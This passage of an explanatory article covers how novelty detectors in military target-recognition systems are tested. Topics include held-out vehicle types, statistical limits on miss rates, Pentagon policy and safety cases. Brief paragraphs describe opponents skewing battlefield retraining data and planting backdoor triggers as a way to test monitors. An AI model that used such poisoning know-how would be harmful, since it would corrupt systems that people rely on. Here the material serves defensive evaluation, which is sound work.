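Teaching a network to ignore paint also has risks. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that software trained to recognise military buses should not extend the label to school buses. A novelty detector faces the same problem, because the wider the range of vehicles it treats as known, the fewer new ones it can flag.

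Rapid retraining on images from the battlefield also gives an opponent more influence over what the detector learns to treat as normal. The National Academies describe this as an inherent trade-off. Developers could keep an unchanged copy of the original detector and compare it with each update on a fixed set of known and unknown inputs. If an update accepted many unknowns that the original had flagged, they could examine the new training images before deploying the update. This check would reveal a gradual shift only if the fixed set included the kind of input the opponent was trying to get accepted.

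## How detectors are tested against unseen cases

To check a detector's answers, testers need inputs that they already know but the detector has not seen. They can leave a vehicle type they already have out of the training data, simulate one, or ask outsiders to supply an unexpected case. These all stand in for a weapon that an opponent has not yet shown.

### Six kinds of test

The table runs from the least realistic kind of test to the most realistic.

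| Unknown inputs | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or unrelated images | The detector rejects gross faults, such as a broken sensor | Whether it would flag any new vehicle |
| Real types held out of training | It flags some vehicles it has not learned | Newer types, other places and sensors |
| Simulated new types | It flags a design nobody has imaged | Whether it reacted to the design or to the simulation |
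| New types at new sites or with new sensors | It separates a new vehicle from a new view | Deliberate deception |
| Surprise objects in a live trial | Sensor, software and crew cope together | How often they would cope, because the objects are few |
| An opponent who adapts | The detector withstood that opponent's attempts | Opponents with more time or other ideas |

Testing a detector on noise or unrelated images is useful mainly for exposing serious faults, because a detector that passes may still miss every new tank. Without outlier exposure, for example, Inkawhich's radar classifier usually rated a handwritten digit as more familiar than a known vehicle.

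Holding out a real vehicle type keeps the sensor, terrain and processing the same, so ideally only the vehicle changes. Testers can also control the difficulty by choosing which similar types to hold out with it. The BTR-70 is harder to recognize as unknown if the similar BTR-60 is among the known types than if both are held out. However, testers can only hold out types that someone could obtain and image, and most of those in MSTAR are Soviet designs from the Cold War.

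Simulation can produce images of a vehicle type for which no real images exist. Testers can also change one part at a time, for example by adding launch tubes to a familiar truck, to see which changes trigger a flag. As with simulated outliers in training, the detector may react to the simulation instead of the vehicle, so testers need simulated images of known vehicles as a control. If a detector flags 90% of simulated launchers but also 85% of simulated known tanks, it is reacting mainly to the simulation and hardly at all to the launcher.

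New sites and sensors need a similar control. Suppose testers obtain these results, which are invented for illustration:

| | Known vehicles flagged | New vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original site | 5% | 70% |
| New site | 60% | 75% |

The detector is 14 times as likely to flag a new vehicle as a known one at the original site, but only 1.25 times as likely at the new site. The flags at the new site therefore mostly reflect the change of place. Testers can discover this only if they take both known and new vehicles to both sites, since the results for new vehicles alone would suggest that the detector works slightly better at the new site.

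In a live trial, someone outside the development team should choose the surprise objects and keep them secret until the developers have finalized the software and its threshold. The crew should not know when these objects will appear, or they will watch for them more closely than they would in service. Live trials are expensive, so they usually include few new objects.

*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) lists small samples and unrealistic conditions among the weaknesses of current military testing. It proposes combining evidence from tests of different fidelity, meaning how closely a test reproduces the real system and its surroundings. For example, a simulation might cover a new launcher from every angle, and a few live runs could then check the angles where the detector did worst.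 If the simulated and live results disagree for vehicles tested both ways, the simulated results for other vehicles deserve less trust.

The most demanding test uses an opponent that observes the detector's responses and tries again, like the learning jammer that Aissou and colleagues simulated. A successful attack proves that the detector has a weakness, but attackers may fail only because they ran out of time. Testers should therefore report how many attempts the attackers had, what they knew about the detector and which changes they were allowed to make.

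### Why new types count for more than images

A test might include 1,000 images of each of three new vehicle types. Those 3,000 images are good evidence about the three types, but the test is meant to predict how the detector responds to another new type, and it has only three examples of that. If the detector misses one type of launcher, more images of that type would mostly repeat the same failure.

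Testers can instead count types. They first need a rule for when the detector has missed a type, such as flagging fewer than half of its images. Suppose the detector would miss a share m of all new types. If testers draw n types at random and independently, the chance that it misses none of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the value of m for which this chance is 5%:

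m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| New types tested, none missed | Miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |

With three types, a detector that misses 63% of all new types would still have a 5% chance of catching all three, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Treating the 3,000 images as independent would lower the 95% upper limit on the miss rate from 63% to 0.1%. With 20 types, a single miss raises the limit from 14% to about 22%.

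The main public collections do not have sixty types. MSTAR has ten and *ATRNet-STAR* has 40, and some of these have to serve as known classes.

Researchers can get more out of a small collection by repeating the test with different types held out. Zhao and colleagues reported one of the 220 ways to choose nine known aircraft types from 12. Lee and Kim reported three of the 252 ways to split ten types into five known and five unknown, and swapping the known and unknown groups was enough to turn a good result into a poor one. Inkawhich held out three of ten types at random in each of 250 runs, which would be expected to cover about 105 of the 120 possible choices.

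If a paper reports only one split, that split may also be an easy one, chosen by luck or on purpose. If one split in ten gives an AUROC above 0.9, a researcher who tries seven splits at random has a 52% chance of finding at least one that does. The published figure would be correct, but it would describe an unusually easy case. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the splits before they see any results, or by reporting every split they try.

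Testing all 252 splits shows how much the result for one vehicle type depends on which others the network has learned, but it does not provide 252 independent results. Each type is unknown in 126 of the splits, and the evidence still comes from only ten types. Even if the detector missed none of them, the upper confidence limit on its miss rate for new types would be 26%.

Another option is to hold out one type at a time. With ten types, this takes ten training runs instead of 252, and each type serves as the unknown once. Any close relatives of the unknown type stay among the known ones, which is often the hardest case.

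All these limits assume that the test types are a random sample of the types the detector will meet. But test collections contain whatever vehicles were available, and ten launchers on the same chassis are closer to one independent example than to ten. Enemies also choose their disguises deliberately. If a detector misses 5% of possible disguises, an enemy who can try 20 unrelated ones has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it on every vehicle. The miss rate in battle could approach 100%, even though the 5% figure was correct.

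### Errors that make results look better

Testers often make the mistake of setting the detector's threshold with the same unknown cases they use to test it. If they lower the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar launchers in the test, that figure does not show how often it would flag other new vehicles, which may score lower. The lower threshold may also cause many more false alarms on known vehicles.

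Choosing a detector by its score on the test unknowns has a similar effect. Suppose a team compares 20 detectors that all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and their measured values vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03. If these errors are independent, the top-scoring detector will have a measured AUROC of about 0.86 on average, although it is no better than the others.

To keep the test cases unseen, a team can tune the detector on one set of unknown types and test it on another. With ten vehicle types, it could use five as known types, two for tuning and three for the final test. With only three test types, the true miss rate could be as high as 63% even if the detector detects all three.

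Types that testers treat as unknown can also appear in a network's earlier training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, warn of this for foundation models, which are large networks trained on vast and varied data. Such a model may have learned from photographs of a launcher that testers later present as unknown. Its features might then distinguish the launcher from tanks far better than they would a weapon that has never been photographed.

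This kind of training can be an advantage in service, because some new weapons appear in parades or news photographs before they reach a battlefield. A test should therefore report separately on types that were public when the training data were collected and on types that appeared later. This may be impossible for an outside tester, since Seif and colleagues note that the US Department of Defense may have no access to the data a company used for training. The department may hold sensitive data that it cannot share with the company, and it could use images of vehicles from those data as unknowns, because the company is unlikely to have trained its network on them.

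A detector can also tell new vehicles from known ones by their backgrounds, for instance if all the new vehicles stood on gravel and all the known ones on grass. One check is to remove the vehicle and its shadow from every test image and recalculate the AUROC, which should fall to about 0.5. If it stays at 0.85, the detector can largely separate the two groups using the background alone.

Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 detection algorithms by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. Training on unreliable labels clearly made detection worse overall, though not in a systematic way. Many of the algorithms could not distinguish known inputs that the classifier had misclassified from truly unknown inputs. A test that includes only correctly classified known inputs would hide this weakness.

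AUROC alone does not show how a detector performs at a particular threshold, which is how Lee and Kim's detector could score well and still miss most unknown vehicles. For safety-critical systems, Hodge and colleagues consider missing few unknowns more important than a high AUROC, provided false alarms do not become too frequent. A useful report therefore gives the share of each new type flagged at a threshold fixed before testing, and the number of false alarms per hour.

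### What the Pentagon requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, cited here in its January 2023 version. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That period ended in early September, so the wording below may be out of date.

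The 2023 directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further operator intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

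The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) reproduces the directive's clauses on testing, which require realistic tests that include analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Testers must verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements" and confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram it on new input data. The military must also monitor whether changes in the system's surroundings require further tests.

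None of these clauses sets a minimum detection rate for unknown classes. The robustness clause takes its standard from the design requirements, so if those do not mention unfamiliar vehicles, a system could meet the clause without being tested on any. The reprogramming clause applies to unknown types only after someone has noticed them. The duty to monitor the surroundings is closer to OOD detection, but it applies to the organisation that owns the weapon and does not require a detector in the weapon itself.

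The guidebook, dated September 2025, offers methods instead of binding rules. Several would help to test a detector:

- **Automatic domain randomisation** varies a simulated scene by changing the weather, terrain, sensor noise or the size and position of objects. Testers set the ranges. It can produce thousands of condition shifts, but it produces a new type of launcher only if someone has included that possibility.
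- **Boundary testing** searches for conditions where a model's output changes rapidly, then directs real tests to them. It is well suited to finding the angle at which a known tank becomes unrecognisable. It could overlook a launcher that the classifier confidently calls a tank from every angle, because the output there hardly changes.
- **Failure path testing** deliberately gives the system invalid or unexpected inputs and checks what follows. For a detector, testers could present an unknown vehicle and check that the flag appears, the system withholds the label and the operator receives a clear message.
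- **Cognitive instrumentation** records what happens inside the system during a test. If the system misses a launcher, the record could help testers determine whether the fault lay in the sensor, the training data or the program.

The Department of Defense also describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor wrapped around the software under test watches an autonomous system in operation and intervenes by fixed rules when something is wrong. Such a monitor could keep a drone inside its permitted area whether or not the drone had recognised an unfamiliar vehicle, but it could not identify the vehicle.

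Military targeting rules also affect what a flag can achieve. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text describes future systems in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. The only public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot check what the current one requires when a system meets an object it does not recognise.

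### Research programmes, tools and trials

The National Academies, in their 2023 report for the Air Force, conclude that AI models cannot robustly detect whether data are out of distribution. They also describe gradual shifts in the data, which dirt on a sensor or an update to its software can cause, as a major challenge. The first conclusion is broader than the test results support, since detectors often do well on unknowns that differ greatly from the training data, but it is a fair warning about unknowns that resemble the training data.

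They also suggest testing a monitor by making the AI model fail on purpose and checking whether the monitor detects the failure. Their example is a backdoor attack, in which an opponent plants examples in the training data so that a hidden trigger later causes errors. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, but they can simulate one. They could apply the same approach to novelty by picking new vehicles that the classifier confidently mislabels and measuring how many the detector flags. This would test the detector on the errors that matter most, which might be rare in a random sample of unknowns.

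In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Some teams devised novelties and others built systems to detect and adapt to them, which made it harder for developers to prepare for a particular surprise. Much of the work used games, where testers could change a rule partway through. The test design is sound, but detecting a changed rule in a game is weak evidence that a radar system would flag a new type of tank as unfamiliar.

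Detectors can perform poorly even with a sensible threshold, as a small public example shows. DataEval's *Identify out-of-distribution samples*, a tutorial for a Python toolkit whose intended users include test engineers, trains detectors on the handwritten digits 0 to 7 and treats 8 and 9 as unknown. It sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores.

| Detector | Known digits flagged | Unknown digits flagged |
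|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, by angle between features | 4.8% | 37.0% |
| Nearest neighbour, by straight-line distance | 4.2% | 21.8% |
| Autoencoder | 7.3% | 27.4% |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Autoencoder with a model of its codes' density | 5.7% | 16.3% |

The variational autoencoder flagged unknown digits slightly less often than known ones, so flagging inputs at random would have worked about as well. But all five detectors, including this one, gave unknown digits a higher novelty score on average. A tester who checked only the averages, as the tutorial does for the plain autoencoder, would have passed all of them.

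These figures are a demonstration, not a ranking of methods. The networks trained for only three passes through the data, and 8 and 9 are one of 45 pairs of digits that could have served as unknowns. The nearest-neighbour detectors also appear to have used the eight logits rather than the network's 64-feature layer, because each image produced eight numbers. DataEval gives an expected detection rate of 20% to 80% for this example and nearly 100% when the unknown data are completely different. A military team would still need to measure the rate on its own vehicles.

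Less public information is available about current military trials. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the US Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, tested its aided target recognition software with an operational unit. Soldiers' comments helped the centre adapt the software to drone missions. The Army plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, but the centre is first combining the software with another Army programme that coordinates groups of drones.

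The Army trains the software on images of relevant targets from a range of environments so that it can find hidden or camouflaged ones. This prepares it for known targets under new conditions. The report gives no detection or false-alarm rates and does not mention vehicle types absent from training, so it doesn't show whether the software can handle unknown types. The flight test would be a good chance to include unknown types, provided the organisers kept them secret from the developers.

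### Using a detector in a safety argument

Developers of aircraft, medical devices and other safety-critical systems often have to make a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Hodge and colleagues at the University of York reviewed how OOD detection could contribute to such arguments. Their review covers autonomous systems in general and includes no tests on weapons.

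A safety case starts from an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which developers claim the system is safe. Hodge and colleagues use a car that recognises traffic signs to explain three ways a system can fail. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may appear in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that is well represented in the training data. A detector should ideally find all three kinds of failure, although the remedies differ.

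When a detector shows where a system is weak, engineers can collect more data or narrow the conditions in which the system is used. A car company might limit its system to motorways. A military developer has less freedom, because its system may encounter new enemy vehicles even if it isn't meant to handle them. The developer can still restrict what the system does, for instance by letting it identify vehicles but not choose targets.

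Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements early, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". This is sensible, but a detection rate for unknown inputs is meaningless until someone specifies which unknowns the test will use. They acknowledge elsewhere that results depend heavily on this choice. A requirement to flag 90% of new vehicles is easy to meet if the test uses buses, but may be impossible if it uses variants of a known tank. The requirement should therefore specify the kinds of vehicle, the number of types and who selects them.

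The argument then has to connect the detector to a hazard. Suppose the hazard is an attack on an unfamiliar civilian vehicle that the system has labelled a military target. Assume that one contact in 200 is an unfamiliar civilian vehicle, the detector misses 30% of them, the classifier labels half of the missed ones as targets and an operator wrongly approves one in ten of those. The expected number of such attacks per million contacts is

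1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 75

If the only evidence for the detector were a test in which it missed none of three new types, a miss rate of 63% could not be ruled out, and the figure would rise to 158. If the system moved to a region where one contact in ten was an unfamiliar civilian vehicle, the figure would be 1,500 even with the original detector. A better AUROC would not by itself reveal either problem.

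Multiplying the rates also assumes that the steps fail independently. A civilian lorry that looks enough like a launcher to pass the detector may fool the operator too, particularly if both rely on the same image. The true figure would then be higher than 75.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are detectors built into the classifier, from wrappers, which are separate models placed around it. A filter needs less computing power than a wrapper, but its performance is closely tied to the classifier's. A wrapper is often specific to one model, but it can give an independent judgement. Independence is valuable in a safety argument because a filter that uses the classifier's features may miss a launcher for the same reason the classifier mislabels it. A separate model trained on the same images could still share the weakness.

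They also criticise studies that treat "in distribution" as "safe" and "out of distribution" as "unsafe", because a system can handle an unfamiliar situation safely and still make a dangerous mistake about a familiar vehicle. Their example is a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which should still avoid obstacles under a black one. A detector that flags every change in colour would stop the robot needlessly. For a weapon, an unfamiliar paint scheme may be irrelevant to whether a vehicle is civilian, but a small red cross on a familiar truck is decisive.

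A detector that normally answers in 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes two seconds may be useless against a fast missile. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report computing times and even fewer consider the worst case. Most research also evaluates the detector's accuracy without tracing how its errors affect the whole system.

The safety case has to remain valid after the system enters service. In the example above, the military would need to monitor whether unfamiliar civilian vehicles still made up about one contact in 200. The detector's flags are not enough to measure this, because they omit the unfamiliar vehicles it misses and include known ones it flags by mistake. Analysts would have to identify the contacts in a random sample of all contacts, including those the system had accepted. At that rate, a sample of 2,000 would contain about ten unfamiliar civilian vehicles,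 which is enough to notice a rise to one in ten but not a small change.
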